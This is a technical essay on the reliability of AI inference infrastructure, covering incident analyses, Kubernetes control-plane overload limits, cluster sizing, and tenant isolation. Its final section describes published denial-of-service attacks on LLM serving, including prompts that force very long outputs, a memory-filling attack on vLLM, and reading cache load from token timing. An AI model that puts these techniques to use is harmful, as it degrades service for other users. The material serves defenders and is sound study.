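A DNS cache that keeps old answers only when it gets no response would have accepted the empty answer. For engine addresses, the safer rule is to refuse any update that empties the list or removes more than a set share of it, and to alert an operator. Someone who must disconnect half the engines, perhaps because an intruder has reached them, needs a way to override the rule.

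OpenAI had a smaller incident of this kind on February 12 (OpenAI, 2026). A routine deployment began by removing a configuration resource that an internal service needed to route requests, before new instances with the correct configuration had started. The existing instances, in clusters that served most of ChatGPT's traffic, began rejecting requests. Successful conversation requests fell by about 35% in the worst five minutes, and retries temporarily added traffic. The service recovered within 20 minutes as new instances started.

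OpenAI has changed its deployment configuration so that an upgrade can't delete required routing resources. It would also help if instances kept their own copy of the routing configuration and treated its disappearance as an error. With both protections, a single mistake in the deployment system would not stop requests.

### Old instructions after a pause

Operators often pause a service's automation to protect it, but changes queued during the pause can disrupt the service when automation resumes. OpenAI (2026) reports that such a pause caused about 30 minutes of elevated API errors on March 4. A circuit breaker, a safeguard that stops an operation when something looks wrong, had paused some of the scheduling that assigns computing capacity to models. The systems that manage capacity kept queuing changes based on an increasingly outdated picture of the service. When the circuit breaker was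 released, the scheduler carried out all the changes at once, taking several inference engines out of service together. Engineers restored capacity by reassigning machines by hand.

For example, suppose a model has 40 machines and needs 60. The capacity system checks every ten minutes and requests 20 more. The circuit breaker blocks the move, so at the next check the model still has 40 machines, and the system requests another 20. After an hour, the queue contains 120 moves to fix a shortage of 20 machines, and demand may have fallen by then. OpenAI doesn't describe its queue in this much detail, so its requests may have piled up differently.

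Recording targets instead of moves avoids the duplication, because a target of 60 machines is still 60 however many times a program records it. Kubernetes controllers already work this way. Targets can still be outdated, so after a pause the system should discard the old ones, calculate new ones from current demand and make the changes a few at a time. Making the changes gradually means a real shortage takes longer to fix. OpenAI says it is adding safeguards against large batches after long pauses, and making it easier for engineers to see what its circuit breakers are doing.

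### Credentials that the gateway can check by itself

If the gateway has to check every API key with a central service, an outage of that service can stop all inference. Signed tokens remove this dependency. An issuing service creates a token containing the customer's identity and an expiry time, then signs it with a private key. The gateway verifies the signature with a public key it already holds, so it can check tokens even when the issuing service is down.

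Many model services use long random strings as keys, which can only be validated by looking them up. An operator can do this locally by giving each gateway a copy of the list of valid keys. If the list stores a 32-byte hash of each key, which identifies the key without revealing it, 10 million keys take 320 MB. When the control plane fails, existing customers' keys would keep working, but new customers' keys wouldn't work until the list could update again.

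Both methods make it slower to cut someone off. A stolen token works until it expires, and a revoked key works until the gateway receives a new list. Shorter token lifetimes limit the damage from theft, but programs lose access sooner in an outage. If a program renews a one-hour token when half its life remains, and the issuer fails just before a renewal, the program has only 30 minutes left. A 12-hour token under the same rule would have at least six hours left, which would have outlasted OpenAI's 2024 outage.

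The machines' own credentials need the same attention. In October 2025, credentials expired on some clusters in Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, while the systems for renewing them were down. Redshift's automation tried to replace the machines, but EC2 launches were failing, and the blocked replacements made the clusters unavailable even though they held data and could have answered queries. AWS finished restoring them more than 25 hours after it had repaired DynamoDB's DNS records. An engine with an expired certificate should trigger an alert, and the automation should replace it only when a replacement is ready.

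Local checks help less when a request needs stored user data as well as proof of identity. On July 25, 2026, OpenAI released a configuration update that was incompatible with the running version of an internal service (OpenAI, 2026). The service could no longer retrieve essential user data, and authentication failed for some users of ChatGPT, the API and Codex, the company's coding product. Signed tokens might have kept simple API requests working, but they couldn't have supplied missing conversations or account settings.

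In that incident, engineers rolled the update back after 51 minutes, but a bug kept the deployment system from properly blocking the bad configuration. About an hour and a half later, an automated deployment applied the configuration again and caused another 34 minutes of errors. Undoing a change on the running machines doesn't last if the control plane still records that change as the desired state.

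A service can also fail open, which means admitting requests when the check itself fails. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report on a June 2025 outage, in which a policy update with blank fields reached Google's regions within seconds and crashed the program that checks authorization and quotas for its cloud APIs. Google promised afterward to make more of its checks fail open. This is reasonable for quotas, where the worst result is usually some excess use, but failing open on authentication would admit anyone.

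### Paying for capacity that is already running

During a control-plane outage, an operator may be unable to start new engines, so the ones already running have to be enough. The number needed depends on which failures the operator wants to survive.

A few spare machines are enough to cover ordinary machine failures during a control plane outage. If a service has 500 machines and each fails once every 100 days on average, about five fail each day, and roughly one would fail during an outage as long as OpenAI's.

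A service can't add machines while the control plane is down, so it may run short if demand rises. For example, an autoscaler might reduce a service to 200 machines at four in the morning. If the control plane then fails, the service still has only 200 machines when customers start work. To get through a four-hour outage, an operator has to keep enough machines running at all times for the highest demand expected in the next four hours, which gives up part of the savings from autoscaling.

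Surviving the loss of a whole zone costs the most. In an example from AWS's *Zonal services*, a workload that needs six servers has to run nine across three zones, so that six remain if one zone fails. A service in three zones needs 150% of its peak requirement because any two zones must be able to carry the full load. The figure is 200% with two zones, 133% with four, and 120% with six. Adding zones lowers the cost, but only if the operator can obtain accelerators in all of them.

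The Amazon Builders' Library expresses the three-zone rule in terms of tested load, with each zone normally running at no more than about 66% of the load its operators have tested it at. For inference, the test needs to use prompts and answers of realistic length as well as a realistic number of requests.

Launching replacements only when a zone fails would save the 50%. AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* describes this approach as cheaper but dependent on a working control plane and free capacity elsewhere. Other customers in the failed zone will be competing for that capacity too.

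On October 20, 2026, a cable fault cut power to one of the three zones in Google Cloud's London region, and the backup generators failed to start (Google Cloud, 2026). Kubernetes clusters tried to add nodes in the other two zones, but available capacity limited how many they could add, and autoscaling slowed as its underlying systems degraded. A critical data-plane job in BigQuery, a data analysis service, depended on autoscaling and couldn't scale up. Google has since removed that dependency. Customers of the Bigtable database who already had copies with enough capacity in other zones switched to them automatically.

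Keeping three copies protects against the loss of a zone only if they are spread across zones. Apigee, Google Cloud's API management product, keeps three copies of its data and should survive such a loss. But a scheduling mistake had put two of the three in a zone that lost power, and customers in the affected clusters saw errors for more than seven hours. An operator should check where the spare engines are, since the control plane may have moved them.

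Adding 50% more accelerators is expensive, but an operator can use the spare capacity for work that can wait, such as processing documents overnight, and drop that work when a zone fails. The engines or the gateway have to be able to drop it without a command through the Kubernetes API server. Otherwise, the capacity may not be available when the service needs it. Operators who can't afford full coverage can decide in advance which customers or models will keep working.

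### Getting back in

In December 2024, OpenAI's engineers knew the cause of the failure as soon as customers were first affected, but they needed more than an hour to regain control of the first cluster. OpenAI concluded that it needed "break-glass" mechanisms, which give engineers emergency access when normal access fails.

For emergency access to a Kubernetes cluster, engineers need a network path to the API server that ordinary programs can't use, and some API server capacity reserved for emergency use. They need credentials that don't depend on the company's normal login system, which may have failed too. They also need a way to cut off the source of the load without using the API server, such as a firewall rule that blocks calls from the nodes. OpenAI blocked those calls, but it had to work out how during the outage.

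Access to the control plane doesn't help engineers repair a machine that has lost its network connection. On June 9, 2025, a routine operating-system update on OpenAI's cloud GPU servers restarted a network service, which conflicted with another networking program and removed the machines' routes. Error rates peaked at about 35% for ChatGPT and 25% for the API. Engineers had to reinstall the system on the affected machines, and service wasn't fully restored until 3 p.m. the next day, more than 15 hours after the incident began. OpenAI said recovery took longer because it lacked emergency tools for restoring the network. A separate management network that reaches each machine's hardware directly would have given the engineers another way in. A program on each machine that restores the last working routes when the machine loses contact might also have restored access.

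Emergency tools can have hidden dependencies. Google took about an hour to post its first public notice of the June 2025 outage because the outage had taken down its status page, according to the report that Ventrata reproduces. Some customers also ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and got no warning. The emergency credentials, the instructions for using them and the monitoring that shows whether they worked should be somewhere the failed cluster can't affect.

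Emergency access is attractive to intruders because it bypasses the normal controls, so every use should trigger an alert. Engineers should practice with it before they need it in an emergency.

### Restarting hundreds of machines at once

Sometimes the engines stop too, because a zone loses power or a bad update forces the operator to restart everything. The service then needs the model store, the Kubernetes API server and DNS at the same time, when all three are under much more load than usual.

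Suppose 500 machines each have to load 140 GB of weights, about the size of a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. That is 70,000 GB in total, or 560,000 gigabits. If the machines share a store that can send one terabit per second, loading takes at least 560 seconds, or more than nine minutes. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that starting a single model of about that size normally takes around 160 seconds in total.

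Loading the machines in batches also lets the service start answering requests much sooner. If all 500 download at once at the same speed, each gets two gigabits per second and none has a complete model until nearly the end of the nine minutes. If the operator lets 50 load at a time, the first 50 have their weights after 56 seconds and the last 50 still finish at 560. The average wait falls from 560 seconds to 308. This assumes that each machine can download at about 20 gigabits per second, which 50 machines would need to use the store's full speed.

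Timeouts can turn a slow restart into one that never finishes. With all 500 machines downloading together, each has received about 75 GB after five minutes. If the downloads time out then and restart from the beginning, no machine will ever load the model. AWS had a similar failure in October 2025. After DynamoDB recovered, the system that manages EC2's physical servers had to renew its claim on a huge number of them. The renewals took so long that they timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. The system made no progress until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of its machines to clear the queues.

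Retries need random delays for the same reason. When Google's policy-checking program restarted in June 2025, its many copies read from the same database and overloaded it. They didn't use randomized exponential backoff, in which each copy waits longer after every failure and adds a random delay so that they don't all retry together. Google finished rolling out its fix within 40 minutes, but its large central US region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover.

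The simplest way to take load off the model store is to keep a copy of the weights on each machine's own disk. At five gigabytes per second, a disk can load 140 GB in 28 seconds, however many other machines are restarting. But the operator has to distribute each new model before it is needed. Machines can also copy the weights from one another. In *FlashBoot* (2026), a system for loading models across a rack of GPUs, each GPU reads from one other GPU, and the transfer speed stayed nearly the same as more GPUs joined. This method needs at least one machine with a complete copy, so it works when machines are added or some of them fail, but it can't replace the store if every machine loses its copy.

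Loading weights accounts for only part of the startup delay. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how long vLLM took to start six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on a machine that had never run them. Startup took 57 to 85 seconds, and loading weights from a local disk took only 5% to 11% of that time. For a model with 7 billion parameters, loading took 6.9 seconds and compiling the model for the GPU took 24.4 seconds. Most of the remaining time went to starting programs and measuring how much memory was available for the KV cache.

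Every machine repeats most of that work and gets the same result. Kim and colleagues found that the compiled files for the 7-billion-parameter model took up 34 MB, and that reusing them saved 27.2 seconds. Their full system, which also prepares programs in advance and shares weights through a common memory pool, reduced start-up to between 11 and 21 seconds. They tested it on two servers with emulated shared memory, so it may not do as well in a large cluster. An operator can get part of the benefit by storing the compiled files alongside the weights, provided the machines have compatible hardware and software. For the 500 machines that share one store, the nine minutes of loading would still be the larger delay.

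During a restart, DNS and service discovery have to come up before the programs that use them, and nothing the cluster needs to start should run only inside that cluster. If the only image registry runs on the Kubernetes cluster, for example, Kubernetes may be unable to start the registry because it can't download the registry's own image. After its 2024 outage, OpenAI planned better caching and adjustable rate limits for the resources its clusters need at start-up, and regular drills in replacing a whole cluster quickly.

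Operators should also bring traffic back gradually, as Google did in London. Restarted engines begin with empty caches, so a service that depends on cached results could be too slow for its usual traffic even with every engine running. A full load of customers retrying their failed requests could then overload it again.

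## Protecting the control plane from overload

The Kubernetes API server is busy even when nobody is deploying anything, because every kubelet regularly renews a lease, a small record showing that its node is alive. *How Google Does It* (Massri and Różacki, 2025) describes a test cluster of 130,000 nodes in which these renewals alone produced 13,000 writes per second. That is one renewal per node every ten seconds, so a 5,000-node cluster would produce 500 writes per second at the same rate.

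Kubelets also keep watches open. A watch is a standing request for the API server to send each change to an object as it happens. According to Google Cloud's *Best practices for planning for large GKE clusters*, a guide to its managed Kubernetes service, each node opens a watch for every set of passwords or settings that its pods use. More than 200,000 watches in one cluster can make the control plane restart repeatedly. A 5,000-node cluster reaches that number with 40 watches per node.

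Engine failures add to this load. When an engine fails a health check, Kubernetes removes its address from the service's list, which a networking program on every node watches. If an overload makes 200 engines in a 5,000-node cluster fail their checks and then recover, the list changes 400 times. Sending each change to every node takes two million notifications, although Kubernetes can combine some of them. Too many customer requests can therefore slow the control plane even though none of them reaches the API server.

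Operators also install their own agents on every node, so the control plane receives each agent request once per node. Deployment tools can also strain it from a single machine. *Control plane pressure and API throttling*, a guide from the Kubernetes vendor Cloudfleet, gives the example of tools that list everything they manage once a minute. One misconfigured tool can send thousands of requests per hour. Each request may return thousands of objects, so the load can be heavy even at 3,600 requests an hour, or one per second.

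An overload can also make itself worse. According to Kubernetes' *API Priority and Fairness*, controllers that can't renew their leader claims restart and reload everything they track, which adds requests that take a lot of work to serve. Clients that retry immediately after an error add to the load.

### Separate machines and reserved capacity

Managed Kubernetes services run the control plane on separate machines, so engines and gateways can't take its processor time. Amazon EKS, for example, runs each cluster's control plane across three Availability Zones and automatically replaces unhealthy control-plane nodes.

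Running the control plane on separate machines does not limit the requests it receives over the network, so it also needs enough capacity for peak load. EKS adds capacity as a cluster grows, but with a delay. AWS's *Kubernetes Control Plane* advises customers not to grow a cluster by 10% or more at a time, such as from 1,000 to 1,100 nodes. Growing from 200 nodes to 500 by 9% at a time takes 11 steps.

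AWS's *Amazon EKS introduces Provisioned Control Plane* (2025) announced a way to reserve control-plane capacity in advance, which suits a service that may need to start hundreds of engines quickly. The largest size has twice the request capacity of the next largest, according to AWS's *Amazon EKS announces Service Level Agreement and new 8XL scaling tier*. A larger control plane can handle more requests, but a faulty program running on enough nodes can still overload it.

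### Seats and queues

Kubernetes limits how many requests an API server handles at once. API Priority and Fairness, which is on by default, divides that capacity among different kinds of requests. The unit of capacity is a "seat", and an ordinary request takes one. On EKS, every cluster has at least two API servers, each of which starts with 600 seats and can grow to 2,000.

When a request arrives, the server compares it with a list of rules, which look at who sent it and what it asks for. The first matching rule assigns the request to a priority level. The standard configuration has separate levels for node health reports, leader elections, built-in controllers, programs running in pods, and people typing commands, among others. Each level gets seats in proportion to its configured shares:

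seats for a level = total seats × the level's shares ÷ all shares, rounded up

The level for programs in pods has 100 of the 245 default shares, so it gets 245 of the 600 seats.

Requests wait in queues when their level's seats are full. Kubernetes usually treats all requests from one account as a single flow and assigns each flow a few of the level's queues. A new request joins whichever of those queues has the least work waiting, and the queues take turns. With 128 queues and six per flow, a quiet account almost always has a queue that one flooding account doesn't reach. The chance that both accounts get the same six is about one in 5.4 billion, according to the feature's design document, *KEP-1040* (2019).

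This works less well when many accounts flood the server at once. With seven queues per flow, 16 flooding accounts would cover all of a quiet account's queues about 2.4% of the time. The server rejects a request with a 429 "Too Many Requests" error if its queue is full or it waits too long.

### A flood of 5,000 queries

Suppose a telemetry agent on each of 5,000 nodes sends a query at the same moment, and each query takes one seat for one second. The operator has given these agents their own priority level with 60 of the API server's 600 seats and does not let that level borrow more. The server answers 60 of the agents' queries per second, so it needs about 83 seconds for all 5,000. Other users keep the remaining 540 or so seats. If the agents could take all 600 seats, they would finish in about eight seconds, but nobody else could use the server until then.

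The operator creates this level by adding 27 shares to the default 245. The formula gives 600 × 27 ÷ 272, or 59.6, which rounds up to 60. The other levels shrink by about a tenth.

Real queries may take more seats, because Kubernetes estimates how many objects a list request will return and assigns more seats to a long list. If each query took ten seats, only six could run at once, and the flood would last almost 14 minutes.

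The calculation also assumes that every query can wait in a queue. If all the agents use one account, they form a single flow, and the default settings for programs in pods let a flow queue at most 300 requests. The server therefore starts 60 queries, queues 300 and rejects 4,640. If the rejected agents try again every second, the flood still takes about 83 seconds to clear, but the server rejects roughly 180,000 requests in that time. Each rejection takes little compute, but the server still has to identify the sender before it can classify the request.

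If each agent picks a random start time within a 100-second window, about 50 queries arrive per second, and the server has to reject almost none of them.

### Gaps in the limits

The default rules may put an agent in the wrong level. Many people install agents in kube-system, the namespace for Kubernetes' own components. On EKS, programs there share 98 seats with the scheduler and the built-in controllers, so heavy telemetry competes with the programs that keep the cluster working. The agent needs its own rule or a different namespace.

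Borrowing can also let a flood of requests at one level take idle seats from others. By default, most levels lend some of their idle seats to busier ones, and the server recalculates the loans every ten seconds, so a level may wait up to ten seconds to get its seats back. The level for leader elections never lends. Kubernetes' design document recommends capping what a level can borrow, as in the example above, when its requests are heavier than the server estimates.

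Members of the system:masters group are exempt from the limits. That makes the group useful for emergency credentials, but routine automation in the same group can flood the server.

The feature protects only the API server's processor and memory, not etcd. Each API server enforces its limits independently, so adding servers adds seats and lets more requests reach etcd. OpenAI didn't say how it had configured these limits in its account of its December 2024 outage, so operators shouldn't assume that the defaults would withstand a similar surge of requests.

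General traffic can also hold up the API server's own health checks, because the standard configuration puts both at the same priority level. A kubelet that gets no answer may then restart a server that is only busy. EKS exempts health checks from the limits. An operator who adds the same exemption should block health checks from outside the cluster, because an attacker could otherwise send any number of them.

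The server reports its rejections by level and reason, which helps operators find the cause. Rejections in one level usually mean that a program is sending too many requests. If the server starts rejecting requests in several levels although the workload hasn't changed, the control plane has probably slowed down. Each response carries two headers that identify the rule and level the server applied, so a developer can check how the server classifies a new agent's requests before installing the agent everywhere.

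### Making clients send less

Programs that use Kubernetes' client software can limit their own requests. Southern California Linux Expo's *Kubernetes API Priority and Fairness* (2026) shows a log message from a client that delayed a request for about a second because of its own limit. These limits help when one program gets stuck in a loop, but they do little about 5,000 copies of an agent, because each copy can stay well below its limit while the total is far too high.

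Sending fewer resource-intensive requests helps in both cases. AWS recommends watches over repeated lists because a program with a watch receives only the changes. Several controllers can also share one local copy of the data. A watch holds a seat only while the server sends the existing objects. A program that must list objects can request one namespace, or 500 objects at a time. Retries need random, growing delays here for the same reason they did when Google's policy-checking program restarted in June 2025.

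Services need to limit connections as well as requests. OpenAI (2026) reports that on June 2 a configuration rollout made an internal service connect repeatedly to a shared backend, which used up capacity that several products depended on. API requests waited longer before a model began to process them, and some ChatGPT users couldn't log in. Codex depended on a separate system for its rate limits, and when that system became unhealthy, Codex rejected requests with status code 429, as if customers had sent too many. Engineers stopped the false rejections after about 49 minutes, but the other problems lasted more than two hours.

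A control plane could fail in the same way, although OpenAI doesn't call that backend a control plane. API Priority and Fairness might not have stopped the flood, because it counts requests and does nothing about attacks at lower levels of the network. The backend needs its own limit on new connections from each client, and clients should keep connections open and reuse them.

The Codex rejections were a second fault. A gateway that can't reach its rate limiter should apply a rough local limit or return an error that identifies an internal failure. A wrong 429 misleads the operator too, since a dashboard full of them looks like heavy customer use.

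### Telemetry that bypasses the API server

Most telemetry doesn't need the API server. The kubelet on each node has a list of the pods running there, and the engines publish their own measurements. An agent on the node can read both and send the results straight to the metrics store, so monitoring continues when the API server is down. If agents need information about the whole cluster, one central program can watch the API server and pass the information to them, which replaces 5,000 watches with one. The agents should keep the last copy they received in case that program fails.

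Newer Kubernetes versions reduce the work needed to answer the remaining queries. Since version 1.31, the API server can list one node's pods from its own memory, after checking that its copy is current, instead of reading every pod from etcd. *Under the hood*, by AWS engineers Jeedigunta, Kulkarni and Tripathi, reports that this cut processor use on EKS API servers by 30% and made lists three times as fast. It also reports that paginated list requests still went to etcd unnecessarily in version 1.33 until 1.33.3 fixed the problem. An operator who follows the advice to fetch 500 objects at a time should check for that fix.

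### Slowing the autoscaler down

An autoscaler can create load by reacting faster than engines can start. Suppose a service has 400 engines, a new engine takes three minutes to start, and the autoscaler checks demand every 15 seconds. If it adds 5% at each check and ignores the engines still starting, it will have raised its target to about 718 engines by the time the first new one answers a request. It then has to remove the surplus, and every addition and removal sends changes to all the nodes.

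A damped autoscaler counts engines that are still starting as capacity, limits how many it adds per minute, and waits for several minutes of low demand before removing any. This slows the service's response to a real surge, so it needs spare engines to handle the load in the meantime. AWS also suggests scaling on the number of requests when processor and memory use don't reflect an application's limits. For inference, the number of waiting requests or tokens is usually a better measure, because prompts vary so much in length.

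Having many autoscaled services can also slow autoscaling. By default, Google's GKE supports 300 autoscaling configurations in a cluster and checks each one every 15 seconds. With 2,000 of them, Google Cloud says, it would check each one only every 100 seconds. A company that hosts thousands of customers' models could exceed the default limit, though GKE offers a setting that supports up to 5,000.

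### Splitting the fleet among control planes

An operator can also divide the fleet into several clusters, each with its own API servers and etcd, so that one failed control plane affects only some of the engines. AWS calls this a cell-based architecture. It limits the effects of faulty code as well as overload.

Splitting a cluster also reduces load that grows with the square of the number of nodes. Dividing 5,000 nodes into ten clusters of 500 cuts that load to a hundredth on each control plane. But a deployment system that changes all the clusters within half an hour can still disable them all, as OpenAI's did in December 2024. The operator has to change one cluster first and wait long enough for delayed effects to appear before changing the rest.

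The operator also has to know which models each control plane manages. On July 9, 2025, OpenAI deployed a faulty code change to a control cluster used mainly for low-priority work. The cluster also managed some production inference, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025). API requests to gpt-4.1-mini failed more often for about 20 minutes, and errors in ChatGPT's search feature rose sharply for about 35 minutes. Engineers restored service by rolling back the change.

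Extra API server capacity wouldn't have prevented this, because the cause was faulty code. OpenAI doesn't say whether it tested changes to the low-priority cluster less strictly, but many operators try risky changes on less important work first. That practice is safe only if no production model depends on the cluster.

OpenAI afterward added safeguards to keep production inference off the low-priority cluster and began moving existing production workloads to a production control plane. Both steps are necessary because a rule that rejects production models at deployment may not catch those already running, so an operator has to search for them separately.

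### Clusters of 100,000 machines

Kubernetes is designed to support about 5,000 nodes per cluster, but cloud providers have built much larger clusters. AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports up to 100,000 worker nodes per cluster* (2025) announced a limit high enough for 800,000 NVIDIA GPUs. GKE officially supports 65,000 nodes, half as many as Google's experimental cluster had.

AWS and Google both changed the database behind the API server. Jeedigunta and colleagues report that AWS moved etcd's replication to an internal system, kept the database in memory, and put the busiest types of objects in separate etcd clusters. The last step raised write capacity by up to five times. Google used a store based on Spanner, its distributed database. Ordinary Kubernetes includes neither system, but newer versions can answer reads from the API server's memory, which both companies also relied on.

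AWS tested a cluster in which 30,000 nodes served a small Llama model with vLLM while the other 70,000 ran fine-tuning jobs, and the API server's response times stayed within Kubernetes' targets. AWS also made 1,000 nodes unhealthy and replaced them in under five minutes. In Google's test, an inference service grew to 52,000 pods without destabilizing the control plane. These are strong results for load and for failed nodes, but neither company reports testing a bad change to the control plane itself. In a single cluster like AWS's, such a change could affect all 100,000 nodes.

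Very large clusters also have restrictions that matter for inference. Above 15,000 nodes, GKE doesn't support the cluster autoscaler, the program that adds and removes nodes, so the operator needs other software to do this. A service with more than 100 pods has to be "headless", meaning DNS returns the pods' own addresses instead of one shared address. Google Cloud recommends at most 3,500 of these DNS records per service, even with its more capable DNS product. A model with 10,000 engines would need several service names or another way to find the engines.

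Training is the main reason to accept these restrictions, because it needs thousands of accelerators to work as one system. Jeedigunta and colleagues still recommend cells for loosely coupled applications that can grow by adding copies. Most inference fits that description, since separate copies of a model don't need to communicate.

Anthropic's experience is some evidence for larger clusters. AWS's *Amazon EKS enables ultra scale AI/ML workloads with support for 100K nodes* reports that Anthropic had difficulties with networking, control-plane operations and resource management across many clusters. With the new EKS capabilities, Anthropic's "end user latency KPIs" improved from an average of 35% to consistently above 90%, which presumably means the share of latency targets it met. However, AWS was promoting its own product. It had also improved both the network and the control plane, so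 the figures don't show how much cluster size contributed.

### What smaller control planes cost

Google Cloud argues for using as few clusters as possible because accelerators can then move easily between inference, research and training. Splitting a fleet can leave machines idle in one cluster while another has too few.

Suppose ten clusters each need 100 engines on average, with a standard deviation of ten, and their demand varies independently. Each cluster needs 120 engines to cover demand two standard deviations above average, or 1,200 in total. A single pool would need only about 1,063, because low demand in some clusters partly offsets high demand in others. Separate clusters therefore need about 13% more engines. The real difference is probably smaller, since customers in the same region tend to be busy at the same hours.

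An inference service can make up much of this loss by moving requests instead of machines. If one cluster is full, the gateway can send the request to another that has the same model, although that cluster may not have the prompt's cached results. The gateway then has to keep working when any one control plane is down.

Rarely used models cost more to split across clusters, because each cluster needs its own running copies. A company that runs two engines per cluster for each of 50 small models needs 100 engines with one cluster but 1,000 with ten. Placing each model in only two of the ten clusters would take 200 engines, and every model would still have a running copy if one cluster failed.

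More clusters also mean more upgrades, credentials and monitoring, and the clusters' configurations can drift apart. Automation saves most of the labor, but it can break every cluster at once unless it updates them in stages.

One cluster per zone is a sensible start for a service that already runs in three zones. The spare engines that cover the loss of a zone also cover the loss of a cluster, so this split needs few extra accelerators. An operator might split further if experiments need to be kept away from production or if a cluster approaches the maximum size its control plane can handle.

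## Stopping one customer from exhausting the shared accelerators

Separating model compute from the control plane does not protect customers who share an engine from one another. A hostile customer's requests never reach the control plane, so the Kubernetes API server can stay healthy while the engine runs out of memory.

The control plane takes time to add engines or cut the customer off, and an autoscaler that reacts to queue length adds accelerators to serve the hostile demand at the operator's expense. The limits that protect tenants from each other therefore have to be in the data plane, in the gateway or the engine, where they can take effect on the next request.

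### How many tokens fit on one card

The scarcest shared resource is usually memory for the KV cache. For a standard model, each token takes up

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per value

The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. Each layer keeps several sets of them, called KV heads, and the head size is how many numbers each key or value contains.

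Qwen3-8B is an open model with about 8 billion parameters. Its configuration file, published by its developer Qwen, lists 36 layers, 8 KV heads, a head size of 128 and a 16-bit number format, which takes two bytes per value. Each token therefore takes 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes. Using the file's count of 32 attention heads instead of 8 KV heads would make the result four times too large, because each KV head is shared by four attention heads.

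Suppose the model runs on a card with 48 GB of memory and the engine may use 90% of it, or 43.2 GB. The model files that Qwen distributes total 16.4 GB. That leaves 26.8 GB, enough for about 182,000 tokens, or roughly 180,000 after the engine takes some working memory.

According to Qwen's description, the model handles 32,768 tokens without special settings. Five requests of that length fit on the card, but six need 196,608 tokens, which is more than it can hold. The configuration file allows 40,960 positions, and five requests of that length do not fit.

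An ordinary request might total 1,000 tokens of prompt and answer, so the card could hold about 180 such requests. One request of 32,768 tokens takes up as much room as 33 of these.

Long answers also hold memory for longer. An answer's cache grows steadily as the model writes, so its average size is about half its final size. Doubling an answer's length doubles both the cache's average size and the time it stays in memory, which quadruples the answer's memory use over time. An answer of 8,000 tokens therefore uses 256 times as much as one of 500, but costs only 16 times as much under per-token pricing.

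### Two studies that seem to disagree

Researchers have reached very different conclusions about how much damage long answers do. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found prompts that make models write far more than usual. They report that these prompts can cut a service's throughput to as little as 1% of normal, even within a limit of ten requests per minute. They measured answer lengths on commercial models but tested the drop in throughput only on servers they had permission to overload.

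One of those servers ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti cards, using Transformers, a general-purpose library for running models. Delays grew as hostile requests accumulated. After about 80 of them, the server ran out of memory, and many requests failed or timed out. Another test ran a 70-billion-parameter model on eight Huawei Ascend processors, using an engine that handled requests in the order they arrived.

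Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, found almost the opposite. They ran Qwen3-8B under vLLM on a 48 GB card, with hostile requests that produced very long answers making up between half and three quarters of the total. TTFT for the honest users rose by only 3% to 5.7%. Continuous batching explains most of this, because a long answer occupies one place in the batch while short requests keep entering and leaving the others.

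The honest users did get their later tokens about 7% more slowly, because the GPU reads everyone's cache at each step. *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (2026) treats this as an externality, a burden that long jobs impose on short ones in the same batch.

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between the servers. Li and colleagues found that their Transformers server slowed significantly even when they capped every answer at 256 tokens. Ten such answers a minute come to only 43 tokens per second. In the vLLM tests by Wang and colleagues, a single honest request received about 29 tokens per second while sharing the card with others. The Transformers result therefore comes from a server with very little capacity and is weak evidence of how a modern engine would perform.

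But long answers can harm a modern engine too, once they fill its memory. Suppose a customer sends ten requests a minute with short prompts, every answer runs to the maximum length, and each token takes 35 milliseconds, which is about normal in the vLLM tests. The table shows how much of the 180,000-token cache this customer would need.

| Maximum answer length (tokens) | Answers in progress at once | Cache they need (tokens) | Compared with the card's cache |
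|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 6 | 3,000 | 2% |
| 4,096 | 24 | 49,000 | 27% |
| 8,192 | 48 | 196,000 | 109% |
| 32,768 | 191 | 3.1 million | 17 times as much |

The last two rows couldn't happen as written, because the engine would queue or preempt requests. They show why limiting requests per minute gives so little protection when answers can be long.

The other results from Wang and colleagues fit this explanation. Their figure of 3% to 5.7% applies when the engine has memory to spare. In longer comparisons that filled the cache, the existing attacks they had called ineffective did much more harm. One raised mean TTFT on Qwen3-8B from 0.15 to 1.80 seconds, and another raised it on Gemma3-12B from 0.13 to 10.55 seconds.

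### What a full cache does

Wang and colleagues then designed an attack called Fill and Squeeze, which targets the engine's memory instead of the length of any one answer. It raised the mean time to first token from 0.15 to 11.05 seconds on Qwen3-8B and from 0.13 to 97.83 seconds on Gemma3-12B. The slowest 1% of legitimate requests on Qwen3-8B waited more than six and a half minutes for a first token. Each run cost the simulated attacker less than a dollar at the token prices the researchers assumed.

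Two of vLLM's default behaviors cause the damage. vLLM admits requests in order of arrival, and if the first request in the queue doesn't fit in memory, all the requests behind it wait, even those that would fit (head-of-line blocking).

The other behavior is preemption, in which vLLM evicts the request it admitted most recently, however large it is. Being short one block of memory can therefore force vLLM to process 20,000 tokens again. If the cache stays nearly full, this keeps happening, and the GPU spends much of its time repeating work.

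The tests used vLLM 0.11.2 with one shared memory pool and no memory quota for each tenant. The system did not filter prompts, and it streamed answers to the customer token by token. The main experiments ran on a single GPU. An operator who has changed these settings should expect a different result, and Wang and colleagues don't claim the attack works everywhere.

The attack barely worked on Llama-3.1-8B. Time to first token (TTFT) was slightly lower with the attack than without it. The researchers attribute the weak result to a context limit of 8,192 tokens and the model's tendency to finish early.

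Adding GPUs also weakened the attack. Spreading the model over four cards instead of two greatly reduced the delays, and eight cards neutralized the attack at the strength tested. The extra cache memory helps explain this. Eight 48 GB cards at 90% use provide 345.6 GB and need only one copy of the weights, so about 329 GB is left for the cache, 12 times as much as on one card. However, the operator has to pay for eight cards, and an attacker with a larger budget could send more requests.

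### Token timing reveals memory use

Decode steps slow down as the cache fills, so an outsider can estimate how full it is from the gaps between tokens. Wang and colleagues found that a linear relationship between cache use and token gaps explained more than 95% of the variation when at least four requests ran at once. Cache use stayed below 10% in those measurements, and they note that the relationship becomes less regular near the limit.

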